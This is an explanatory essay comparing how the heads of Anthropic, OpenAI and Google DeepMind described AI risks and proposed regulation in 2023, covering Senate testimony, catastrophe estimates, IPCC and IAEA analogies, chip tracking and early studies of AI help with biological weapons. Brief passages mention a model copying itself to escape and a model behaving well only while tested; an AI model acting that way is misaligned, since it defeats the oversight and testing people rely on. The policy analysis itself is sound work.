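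Amodei admitted that the tests did not work yet. He wrote that the science was in its infancy and that it was hard to discover everything bad a model could do without releasing it widely, which is what creates the risk. He therefore wanted public money for measurement research, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the process. NIST was a sensible choice for designing tests but a less obvious one for enforcing them, since it does not regulate companies. Blumenthal had opened the hearing by calling for a new body with "real enforcement power".

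Amodei also conceded in writing that, because AI systems were so hard to control even for developers who put safety first, strict standards might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped instead that companies would compete to be the first to meet the standards. He did not mention a slowdown in his opening statement, where he spoke only of a difficult balance between risks and benefits.

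The concession explains the rest of Amodei's plan. If the United States makes its own companies wait, it needs a large enough lead to stay ahead while they do, and he argued that chip controls and better security would provide this "breathing room". How much the country could do for safety would then depend on the size of its lead. He did not estimate that lead or say what should happen if it ran out before the models were safe.

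Anthropic soon adopted a voluntary version of the same idea. Interviewers were already asking about its Responsible Scaling Policy by early October 2023. In a later talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Amodei explained that the company measures categories of risk as its models grow and must tighten its security and its conditions for release when the measurements reach set points. Like a capability threshold, the policy ties precautions to what a model can do, but Anthropic writes the rules, runs the process and can change it.

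### Three answers to the obvious question

Early in his written testimony, Amodei asked why anyone who thought the risks so severe would develop the technology, and gave three answers.

One was the benefits. If people could reduce the risks, AI might within a few years speed up treatments for diseases such as cancer, cut the cost of energy and transform education. He has since explained that the medical benefits matter so much to him because his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% only three or four years later (Fortune, 2025). A delay of a few years would mean that some patients die who could have been cured, so he was conceding a lot when he said that a slowdown might be necessary.

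He also argued that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand the technology's power and risks to adversaries with different values. This is an argument against a unilateral American halt, but a much weaker justification for Anthropic in particular, since OpenAI and Google would have kept the country at the frontier without it.

Only his remaining answer was about Anthropic in particular. He wrote that the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them, see dangers early and warn people. The biology study is a fair example, because Anthropic could examine its own models closely and then change them. But outsiders can study models too, as the group that checked GPT-4 before its release had shown. Each additional company at the frontier also gives the others another competitor to worry about.

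Amodei replied that a careful company could start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety work. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial costs. The decision is good evidence that he meant what he said about safety, but it did not prevent a race, which began without Anthropic when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

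### What the 10 to 25 percent covered

Amodei gave the senators no overall probability of disaster in his written testimony or opening statement. At a conference two weeks earlier, an interviewer had asked him whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well but put the chance of their going wrong at 10% or 20%, without defining what going wrong meant.

Amodei gave his better-known and more specific estimate that autumn. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023), a podcast episode of 17 October, quoted him as giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Newcomer did not name the interview, which was most likely The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), a 6 October episode with a chapter on the "Probability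 of AI Catastrophe".

The phrase covers catastrophes that humanity could recover from as well as extinction, so his probability of extinction could be no higher than the figure he gave and could be much lower. The estimate also seems to have combined different causes. CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, a second-hand and not very careful summary, described him as including both AI systems that go wrong and people, organisations or states that misuse them. Its headline gave only the top of his range.

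In the quoted remark, Amodei gave no date for the catastrophe, did not divide the probability between misuse and loss of control, and did not say whether he assumed that governments would adopt the sort of tests he had proposed in July. The estimate may also exclude smaller disasters. A biological attack that killed 100,000 people would have fulfilled his warning to the Senate, but it would hardly have been a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation.

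Amodei gave a single figure in September 2025, at a conference in Washington. Axios' *Amodei on AI* reported that its interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, which Axios defined as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%.

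The two probabilities add up to 100%, so he left no room for a mixed result. He had earlier told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and a future in which that happened, diseases became curable and nobody engineered a plague would not fit easily into either category. The 25% seems to match the top of his 2023 range, but his wording had become vaguer, so one can't tell whether he had grown more pessimistic or only rounded up. Others described the bad outcome more definitely than he had. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called it a "society-ending disaster". A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cited the figure to show that influential people shared a colleague's fear of human extinction.

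A personal probability like this measures how strongly someone believes something. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of an aircraft part by counting failures, but nobody has a set of past civilisations that built advanced AI. No single outcome could prove Amodei's estimate wrong, because he thought a good outcome most likely and gave a bad one a one-in-four chance. Forecasters who make hundreds of predictions can show that events they call 25% likely happen about a quarter of the time, but Amodei could only build such a record on other questions.

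The estimate shows that Amodei meant "catastrophe" literally and did not think it a remote possibility. Someone who puts the chance at 10% to 25% thinks the danger is large enough to justify expensive precautions, and others can fairly ask whether his company behaves as if he believes it. The estimate cannot show whether Anthropic should exist. For that, he would have needed to give two probabilities, one for a world with Anthropic and one for a world without it. His three answers to the Senate only make sense if he thought the first was lower.

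In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios. His claim was more precise than Amodei's because it specified both an event and a deadline. The outcome will be known by 2036, but human survival wouldn't show whether 10% was too high.

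## Google DeepMind: treat AI as seriously as climate change

In his best-known interview of 2023, Hassabis told The Guardian that the world should treat AI's dangers "as seriously as other major global challenges", and gave climate change as his example. He gave no probability of disaster. The interview was online by 24 October, when DailyAI reported on it in *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023). Milmo's Guardian article appeared in print the next day, a week before the Bletchley Park summit.

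Hassabis compared the responses that AI and climate change deserve. "It took the international community too long to coordinate an effective global response" to climate change, he said, and the world must not allow the same delay with AI. He did not claim that AI would do harm the way a warming climate does, though some coverage blurred this distinction. A second-hand report in IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, also said he believed human-level AI was "right around the corner". According to The Guardian, he thought AGI was a long time away, although "we can see the path there".

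The dangers Hassabis named included biological weapons made with AI's help and superintelligent systems that might threaten humanity's existence. Amodei had given most of his Senate statement to biology, and OpenAI's leaders had written their May post about superintelligence. Hassabis covered both subjects in one interview, in much less detail, and did not describe how an attack or a loss of control might happen. He came closest when he singled out planning and memory as abilities that could make later systems risky. These abilities make an assistant more useful because they let it work through a long task without supervision, but a system that pursued a harmful aim over many steps would also need them.

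He still did not consider himself a pessimist, and told the newspaper that AI could be "one of the most important and beneficial technologies ever invented", mainly because of what it might do for medicine and science.

Hassabis's comparison with climate change fitted his complaint about delay better than it fitted the dangers on his list. In May he had signed a statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which can kill millions of people in months or hours. Climate change does its damage over decades, and governments can respond by tightening their policies gradually. Hassabis didn't think there was time for that with AI, and said that research on the existential risk should start "now. I mean yesterday, really", but someone who heard only the comparison might think there was.

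In the published interview, Hassabis blamed the international community for the slow response to climate change and did not mention fossil fuel companies. If AI is compared with climate change, Google DeepMind would correspond to one of those companies.

### From a scientific panel to an inspectorate

Hassabis wanted governments to "start with something like the IPCC", which he described as a scientific and research agreement that produces reports, "and then build up from there". He hoped to eventually see an equivalent of CERN that would do international research on AI safety. After that, he said, there might one day be an equivalent of the IAEA, "which actually audits these things".

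Each step requires more than the one before. A panel needs experts with time to read. A joint laboratory needs money, large amounts of computing power and access to the companies' best models, and auditors need a legal right to examine information that companies would rather keep private. Hassabis's wording became more tentative as the demands grew, from what governments "have to" do to what might happen one day. He didn't say when, or after what event, the world should move from one step to the next. He saw valuable lessons in the comparisons with existing regulators but warned that none was "directly applicable" to AI.

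Hassabis's proposed safety Kitemark, for models that passed a large set of tests, could be introduced before there was an international auditor. The British government had set up a Frontier AI taskforce that year to write guidelines for testing the most advanced models, and The Guardian thought its work could become a benchmark for testing elsewhere. But Kitemarks are generally voluntary, and customers decide how much they matter. Hassabis did not say whether a company could release a model without one. If it could, his tests would be weaker than the ones Altman and Amodei had proposed to the Senate, because a model that failed theirs would be kept off the market.

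### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. The IPCC has 195 member countries, whose representatives take the major decisions, according to the IPCC (2024). It does no research itself. Instead, hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published research, and they use a fixed vocabulary to state how certain each finding is. One working group covers the physical science, another covers the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and a third covers how to limit it.

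The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes how a report comes about:

1. Experts draft an outline, and the member governments agree on the report's scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, a committee that the governments elect, chooses among them.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors write a second draft and a short Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
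5. The authors finish the report, and governments comment once more on the summary.
6. Government delegates meet and approve the summary line by line, in discussion with the authors. They accept the full report as a whole, without going through each line.

The authors have to consider every comment, and the panel publishes the comments with the authors' replies. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its Sixth Assessment Report. The process takes years. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that the organisers of a leading AI conference learn from it, counts six assessment reports in 37 years.

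Line-by-line approval is the oddest step because it lets governments negotiate over sentences about science. It also usefully makes the result hard for them to disown. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the practice, quotes Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chairman, telling governments in 2009 that they had approved the latest report "and therefore have full ownership of its contents".

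The disadvantage is that a government can press for weaker wording. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* relayed an account of one such meeting, where Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear. The scientists who wrote the full report attend to make sure that every change agrees with it, so a government will find it easier to remove a true sentence than to add a false one.

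Even an uncompromising report would only inform governments. The IPCC calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning it sets out the likely results of different choices and lets governments decide. DailyAI wrote that Hassabis and others wanted a "regulatory board" similar to the IPCC or the IAEA, but the IPCC does not regulate. A body that copied it could warn about a dangerous model but not stop anyone from releasing it.

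### The paper from Hassabis's company

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already compared these institutions in much more depth. In July 2023, three of them and eight outside co-authors, including OpenAI staff and Bengio, published a study (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Bengio testified beside Amodei two weeks later. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* first lists jobs that might need international cooperation, such as setting standards or sharing access to the technology, and then groups them into four possible institutions.

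| Institution | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on the opportunities and risks | IPCC | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps check that they do | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology; countries may not join |
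| Frontier AI Collaborative | Bring advanced AI to societies that lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | May spread dangerous models; access alone may not help poor countries much |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | CERN | Companies may not share their models; may draw safety researchers away from them |

The Governance Organization would have the most trouble recruiting members because it would have the most power. Ho and colleagues described several degrees of monitoring. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could check whether each country had adopted and enforced good rules, as aviation and shipping bodies do. Or inspectors could look for large data centres and visit them, partly as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. Stricter monitoring would be harder to get countries to accept, because each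 would worry about its own secrets and about cheating by others.

Ho and colleagues also suggested how to persuade reluctant countries to join. Members could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on membership, or refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation had not certified. Ho and colleagues pointed to aviation, where states keep out flights from places without international certification.

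A CERN for safety would face a different obstacle, because its researchers would need access to the leading companies' models, including Google DeepMind's. Some of the research requires the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to copy it. Ho and colleagues expected companies to resist, because the weights are valuable and a thief could misuse them. They proposed limiting the membership and dividing up the information, and noted that outside researchers could develop some tests without seeing the weights. Google DeepMind could have made Hassabis's second step easier by offering access to its models, but he did not offer this in the interview.

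Hassabis does not seem to have had any part in the paper. He is not listed as an author or in the acknowledgements, which include Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. His name appears only in the references, as a co-author of an article on AlphaFold. Three of the four institutions match the ones he listed in October, but that is weak evidence that he took them from the paper, since these comparisons were common by then. The company's announcement, Ho (2023), *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, noted that many discussions had already drawn on CERN and the IAEA.

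Ho and colleagues were also less confident than Hassabis about where to begin. They thought that agreement among experts "could be a promising first step", but doubted that a commission with broad political representation could achieve it. They suggested that smaller, less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology.

### An idea already in circulation

Others had proposed an IPCC for AI before Hassabis. Ho and colleagues cited a 2018 article that called for an intergovernmental panel on AI. They also cited a March 2023 article in which the astronomer Martin Rees and two co-authors asked the G20 group of large economies for a panel on technological change. Senator Chris Coons raised the IPCC as a model at the 16 May hearing where Altman testified.

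The most detailed version came out days before the interview, on 19 October, in a Financial Times article by Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and later left to start another AI company, Inflection, and Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) reproduces the text. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted an International Panel on AI Safety to tell governments which models existed, what those models could do and how they might develop over the next three years. Like the IPCC, it would do no research of its own and propose no policies, which they thought would protect it from conflicts of interest. Companies would report to it, and if they refused full access, it would collect whatever information was public.

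A fuller version followed within days, on 27 October, and one of its seven authors was Amodei, the head of a rival company. The first institution on Hassabis's list was therefore not a distinctive idea of his. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, wanted the panel to avoid acquiring any regulatory authority and to be "purely fact-finding" at first. This did not conflict with the compulsory tests that Amodei had proposed in July, since the panel would also help to develop benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), which he had said were lacking.

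Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and researchers to run their panel, in place of "political appointees or diplomats". Unlike at the IPCC, government delegates would not be able to strike out sentences they disliked. But governments would not have approved the report, so any of them could dismiss it as the opinion of some experts, several of whom might have worked for AI companies. Suleyman and colleagues listed broad international support among the matters that still needed discussion.

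They also presented the panel as something that should come before much regulation. Suleyman and Schmidt warned against charging "head first into over-regulating" while lawmakers did not understand AI. Learning about a technology before writing rules for it is sensible, but this order also suits the companies, because they will remain unregulated while a government waits for a thorough assessment.

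### How well the comparison holds

Climate scientists could measure the warming they warned about. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said that the average surface air temperature had risen by 0.3 to 0.6 °C over the previous hundred years, and forecast a rise of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued as before. People could check that forecast against later temperature readings. AI researchers can measure the computation that goes into a model and its scores on particular tests, but they have no agreed unit for the danger that a model will escape control or help someone start an epidemic.

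There was also much less research to assess on AI risk than on climate change. Ho and colleagues noted that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, which drew on 14,000 papers. Experts on advanced AI disagreed even about whether it could cause human extinction. Ho and colleagues warned that governments would find it easier to pressure members of an AI panel because they had no established discipline to support them.

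This objection is weaker than it looks, because the IPCC began without consensus on some important questions. In 1995, seven years after its founding, it said only that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Agreement grew partly because scientists repeatedly had to write down together what they knew and how sure they were. An AI panel could begin the same way, by listing disagreements and the experiments that might settle them.

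Access to the evidence is a harder problem. Scientists can measure the air without an oil company's permission, but Anthropic had published no detailed results from its six-month study, the most alarming evidence on AI and biological weapons in 2023. IPCC authors may use industry reports, with extra quality checks, but only if they can see them.

AI also changes much faster than the IPCC's reporting cycle of about six years. By Amodei's figures, the resources used to train a model could grow at least 32-fold in two years. Ho and colleagues observed that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. A panel could publish more often, but only by giving up some of the review that makes the IPCC's reports hard to dismiss. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, adds that the IPCC's reports have tended to understate the pace of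 climate change compared with the upper range of the models' projections. The participants expected a similar body for AI to face the same pressure to understate risks, because developers have strong commercial reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

AI should be easier to govern than climate change in one respect, because governments that agreed on what to do would have far fewer people to persuade. Almost everybody burns fossil fuels or depends on someone who does, whereas in 2023 only a few companies could build the most advanced models, and their chips came from a supply chain concentrated in a small number of countries.

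The most serious difficulty is with the lesson Hassabis drew from climate change. The IPCC had existed for 35 years when he gave the interview, so the slow response he complained about happened despite regular reports from a scientific panel. Governments knew a good deal about the problem and were still reluctant to pay for a solution. A panel can inform governments, but it does little about a country's fear of falling behind its competitors if it acts alone, and that fear is at least as strong in AI.

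Hassabis could reply that he never expected a panel to be enough, so he wanted to build up from it. Suleyman and colleagues also hoped their proposed panel would "pave the way for further cooperation". The history of climate policy gives them some support, since the IPCC's first report provided the basis for the United Nations climate treaty of 1992. But more than three decades after that report, countries still mostly report on their own progress, and no climate equivalent of the IAEA can send inspectors to audit them. If AI policy followed the same path, the auditor Hassabis hoped for might never be created, and he had not suggested any way to create it sooner.

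By February 2025, Hassabis was using the comparison more pessimistically. At an AI summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign a joint statement on AI safety that critics had already called toothless. In an interview there for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis still insisted that the rules had to be international, but he had no specific plan for getting countries to agree. "Just look at climate," he said. "There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well."

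## Where the three positions really differed

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis look further apart than they were, partly because they were answering different questions. OpenAI's leaders wrote about systems that might arrive within ten years, Amodei told senators about the next two or three, and Hassabis told a journalist how governments should respond. In their main statements of 2023 they took these positions:

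| | Altman (OpenAI) | Amodei (Anthropic) | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger stressed | Systems far beyond AGI; in the Senate, serious harm in general | Large-scale biological attacks | Biological weapons and superintelligent systems, without a ranking |
| How soon | Superintelligence conceivable within ten years | Two to three years | Perhaps the next few generations of models; AGI a long time away |
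| Who or what causes it | Mostly left open | Malicious people using a model | Both misusers and the systems themselves |
| Historical comparison | Nuclear energy | Cars and aeroplanes | Climate change |
| First institution wanted | An American licensing agency | Compulsory American safety tests, with NIST overseeing them | An international scientific panel like the IPCC |
| Its powers | Grant, refuse and withdraw licences | Keep a model that fails off the market | Report to governments |
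| Probability of catastrophe | None given | 10% to 20%, later 10% to 25% | None given |

### Differences of emphasis

The missing probabilities tell us little, because Altman and Hassabis may have believed much the same as Amodei without saying so.

The dates also conflict less than they seem, because they refer to different events. Someone could expect AI to help with biological attacks in three years and to outperform human experts in most fields in ten. According to Hendrix, Amodei said under questioning that the risks from truly autonomous models were further off than two to three years, but perhaps not by much. Two weeks earlier, he had placed existential risks at the end of a long period of rapid progress. His answer under questioning put him closer to OpenAI's leaders than to Hassabis, although a model can act on its own without being as capable as AGI.

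All three men mentioned biological misuse, but it mattered much more to Amodei's argument than to the others'. Without it, Altman could still have argued for licensing because of AGI, and Hassabis could still have warned about superintelligence, but Amodei would have lost most of his reason for asking Congress to act quickly.

OpenAI's leaders and Hassabis both expected an inspectorate like the IAEA eventually, but they disagreed about what should come before it. Under OpenAI's plan, companies and then countries would adopt rules that the inspectors would later take over. Hassabis's plan would start with shared research and perhaps no rules.

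### Which danger should drive policy

A regulator worried mainly about people misusing a model would watch its users and anyone who might steal it, and so would need to know whether the company monitors its customers and guards its servers, while a regulator worried mainly about loss of control would watch the model itself.

Altman's example of a dangerous capability was a model's ability to copy itself and escape, while Amodei put tests for misuse before tests for escape. Each accepted the other's test, but a new agency with few qualified staff would have had to decide which to develop first. In his interview, Hassabis listed both dangers without ranking them.

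Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how much each new generation of models helps people make biological weapons, and by testing whether the same models can escape. If that help increased quickly while the models remained very poor at escaping, Amodei would have chosen the right priority for those years. The opposite result would favour Altman's. A low score on the escape tests would be weaker evidence than the weapons measurements, because a model might behave well only during the test.

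### Enforcement, testing or shared knowledge

Altman wanted to start with an agency that could punish companies, Amodei with better tests and a requirement to pass them, and Hassabis with a shared account of the evidence. Amodei gave the best argument against starting with the agency at the July hearing. He said that without a way to measure the risks, the regulatory machinery would be "a rubber stamp". OpenAI's tests were unfinished, so the agency Altman proposed might well have approved whatever companies sent it.

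Russell, testifying beside him, argued for the opposite order, in which enforcement comes first. He told the senators that no government agency could match the money going into AI, which he put at roughly $10 billion a month for start-ups pursuing AGI. He wanted a rule that would force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain prohibitions, such as helping terrorists build biological weapons, until they could show that it would never do so again. On this view, the risk of going out of business would give companies a strong reason to find out how their systems work, while a government that waited for that knowledge before enforcing rules might wait a long time.

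Amodei preferred to stop dangerous models before release, but agreed that regulators needed a power of recall as a backup. Although he was the main advocate of testing, he expected at least one model to pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe, which makes a scheme that only tests models before release hard to defend. Altman's proposal avoided this gap because his proposed agency could withdraw a licence at any time.

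The difference between Amodei and Hassabis was smaller. By the end of October Amodei had put his name to a proposal for an international panel on AI safety, so he evidently thought governments could both set up a panel and require tests. Hassabis wanted tests too, but he didn't say the law should require them.

A government could have tested whether enforcement was ready by giving the same model to several teams of testers who were not allowed to confer. If they reached the same verdict, and it predicted what people later did with the model, an agency could have relied on it. Disagreement between the teams would have supported Amodei's request for money for measurement. Hassabis's order of steps would make sense if governments were holding back because they did not understand the risk, but another report would not help much if they understood it and still held back.

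### One model under three schemes

Suppose an American company wants to train a model with ten times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4. The growth rates in Amodei's testimony for the number and speed of chips imply that computation grows 2.8 to 10 times a year, so a model this size would arrive within one to a little over two years. It would be a normal next product, far short of superintelligence. When the company tests it, the model helps with some steps in making a dangerous pathogen, leaves out others and gets a few wrong.

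Under OpenAI's scheme, the company might need a licence before it starts. It clearly would if the threshold were, say, five times the compute used to train GPT-4, though OpenAI had not published that figure and the agency would have to obtain it. If the threshold were based on capability, the answer would depend on the wording. Altman's improvised version covered a model that "could help create novel biological agents" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). The company's lawyers could argue that unreliable help does not count as help, or that a known pathogen is not novel.

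If the model did need a licence, the agency could stop its release. Altman told Ossoff that he wanted limits on what a released model is capable of as well as on what it does, so training the model to refuse dangerous questions might not satisfy the agency.

Under Anthropic's scheme, the company could start training without permission. Tests at regular checkpoints would probably reveal the problem partway through, and the company would have to deal with it before going much further. Outside testers, including government security experts, would then examine the finished model. They could keep it off the market if it failed, provided Congress had made passing compulsory and given someone the power to enforce it.

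The model might not fail, though. Amodei told the senators that existing AI systems already gave this sort of incomplete and unreliable help, but Anthropic still launched Claude 2 in the United States that same month, after testing it and adding safeguards. If the imagined company followed Anthropic's practice, it would train its model to refuse, watch for users who tried to get around the refusals, and release it.

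Under Hassabis's scheme, the scientific panel could not stop the model's release, and might not know about the model unless the company told it. If the panel did know, it could warn governments that new models were starting to help with dangerous biology, and a government might then use any domestic powers it had. Testers could refuse the model a safety Kitemark, but the company could perhaps sell it without one. Otherwise, the company's managers would decide whether to release it.

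None of the three men said how unreliable a model's help must be for the model to be acceptable, though all three schemes depend on that judgement. Suppose volunteers with no training in biology complete four steps out of ten with the model and three with a search engine. Testers might disagree about whether the model has failed or the difference is noise. The result also depends on who the volunteers are. A trained biologist can spot the model's mistakes and use the rest, so unreliability gives much less protection against experts than against beginners, and the same model could pass with beginners and fail with experts.

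### At home or abroad first

Altman thought the United States should act first, but that the rules would eventually have to work globally. He told Graham that this did not necessarily require a world organisation, as long as the controls had global effect. When Welch said he would have more confidence in an American agency than in international discussions, Altman replied that there was a way to do both. Amodei's testimony proposed no international body. His foreign policy amounted to keeping chips and models away from bad actors. Hassabis wanted to begin with an international panel.

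Marcus gave a reason to expect that national rules might spread. At the May hearing he pointed out that training a large model is too expensive for a company to build a separate one for each of 190 countries, so companies would want governments to coordinate. A company might build its model to satisfy the strictest large market and sell it everywhere. But it could also train one model and cheaply attach different filters in different countries, and then an American rule about what a chatbot may say would protect only Americans. A rule about what the underlying model can do would be more likely to protect people in other countries too.

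The main risk of acting alone is that developers elsewhere catch up. Russell had visited China a month before he testified, and his impression was that Americans had slightly overstated the threat. He said Chinese groups had mostly built copies that were not nearly as good as the American systems, though they clearly intended to lead the world. If he was right, the United States could have made its companies wait for a while, as Amodei's plan required, without losing its lead.

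Researchers could check this by measuring the months between an American model's release and the first foreign model that equals it. A long and stable gap would support starting with American rules. If the gap were short, American rules would mostly change which country's companies released the dangerous model first, and Hassabis would have been right to insist on agreement between countries, even if it came slowly.

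### Reactors, aeroplanes and the climate

Altman's nuclear comparison combined two different arrangements. A national regulator has power over the company that runs a plant, while the IAEA deals with governments and can report a country that breaks its commitments but cannot close its reactors. The authority proposed in OpenAI's post could limit how widely a company released a system and set how securely the company had to keep it. That is more power than the IAEA has, so the IAEA's existence is only limited evidence that countries would accept such a body.

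Durbin had a different doubt. At the May hearing, he set the nuclear examples aside because the American government had been involved in nuclear technology "from day one", whereas private companies had developed modern AI. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who started with a technology that governments already controlled, AI inspectors would have to ask companies for access.

Russell identified the most serious problem with the comparison to power plants, which was that nobody could calculate the risk of a major accident from a language model. He recalled in July that nuclear regulators first required a plant's designers to show that a major accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, then raised this to a million years, and later to 10 million. Engineers could meet these standards because they understood the materials and the designs. The only figures for AI were personal estimates,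 such as Amodei's 10% to 25%, or Bengio's suggestion that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, for which he showed no calculation. An AI licence could therefore certify that a model had passed certain tests, but not that it was safe in the way that a reactor is.

Amodei's comparison with aeroplanes is closer in some ways, since aircraft are also commercial products that private companies design and sell around the world. But it has the same weakness, and Amodei admitted that testing was much less developed for AI than for aeroplanes and cars. Russell thought safe AI needed the kind of predictability that engineers demand of an autopilot.

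Aviation regulators also learn from accidents. Blumenthal noted that American aviation authorities collect reports of failures, while AI companies had no duty to report anything. All three witnesses supported such a duty, and Amodei saw no conflict between it and innovation. But learning from accidents works best when failures are frequent and limited. A regulator can investigate one crash and ground every aircraft of the same type. If the first serious AI accident is an epidemic, regulators will learn from it too late to prevent the harm, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Companies that keep their models on their own servers, as Anthropic did, can withdraw them much more easily.

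The climate comparison has no bearing on inspection, since the IPCC inspects nobody and Hassabis used it mainly to argue against delay.

### Can chips play the part of fissile material?

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without one of them. Altman and his co-writers hoped that regulators could monitor AI in a similar way by tracking computing power. Large models need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Altman told Booker that having only a few companies at the leading edge had some benefit, since regulators would have fewer to watch.

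The comparison works reasonably well while a company is training a model and badly afterwards. Each bomb needs its own uranium, but a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it for almost nothing. Bengio told the July hearing that training a large model could cost $100 million, but that someone could adapt a published one to a particular purpose very cheaply. Inspectors who counted chips would not detect that adaptation.

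Chips also differ from uranium in that the amount needed falls over time. A bomb takes a roughly fixed amount of enriched uranium, but by Amodei's figures for algorithmic progress, a rival could match the model in the example a year later with about half the computation. A government that kept lowering its compute threshold to keep up would gradually cover more developers, including the small ones that Altman wanted to leave alone.

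The chip supply is also a less secure means of control than it looked. Amodei said that a very large share of chips passed through Taiwan at some stage. He thought moving production to the United States would take about five to seven years, longer than he expected to have before AI could help with biological attacks. Russell added that, as he understood it, there were plans to sabotage the factories if China invaded Taiwan. The United States could then lose its control over chips when countries were least likely to cooperate.

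Tracking chips is still useful because it can show inspectors that somebody is training a very large model, and where. It can't show what the model can do, so somebody has to test it as well. Whether that combination is enough depends on how soon small companies could afford to reproduce a dangerous ability that only the largest had at first. If it took years, inspectors would have time to act on what they found. If it took months, they would need to control the models themselves, and OpenAI's plan to rely on tracking computation and energy would look much weaker.

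## Was the warning about biological weapons borne out?

Amodei was the only one of the three whose main warning had a deadline that has since passed. He testified on 25 July 2023 and spoke of two to three years, so his deadline fell between 25 July 2025 and 25 July 2026. AI became much better at biology in that time, and shortly before the period ended Anthropic judged that its own technology could give serious help to some attackers. But nobody has shown in public that AI can do what he warned of, which was to take an untrained person through every difficult step.

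### What would count as being right

Amodei wrote that, without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations", there was a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the specialised steps that public sources leave out.

Amodei did not predict an attack, so he could be right even if nobody attempted one. He warned of a substantial risk but gave no probability, so the models could fall short of the abilities he warned about without proving him wrong.

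The condition about guardrails affects how the forecast can be fairly tested. Companies did add safeguards, so a chatbot that refuses a dangerous question might still be able to answer it without them. Testers therefore have to remove the safeguards before measuring how much the chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon.

Amodei would have been clearly right if people without specialist training could usually complete all the hard steps with an unprotected model and usually could not without one. He would have been clearly wrong if the best models of July 2026 still filled in only some of the steps, and unreliably, as he said the models of 2023 did.

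### Reassuring results from the models of 2023

The first public tests came out in January 2024, six months after the hearing. One was from RAND, an American research organisation whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had raised similar concerns with the Senate before Amodei did. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 teams of researchers to play malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and write a plan for a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

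Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). In the main comparison, which covered 12 of the teams, those with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, a gap that chance could easily produce. None of the 15 plans was rated satisfactory.

With so few teams, the exercise could have missed a moderate effect. Who was on a team also seemed to matter more than the chatbot. Two extra teams that knew little about biology or chatbots came last and third from last, despite having a chatbot. A team of experienced chatbot users came first, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score to careful reading rather than to the chatbot. One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards rather than the limits of its knowledge.

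The teams also only wrote plans. For this reason, Walsh (2024) thought, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that RAND had probably overstated its conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report, where they said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

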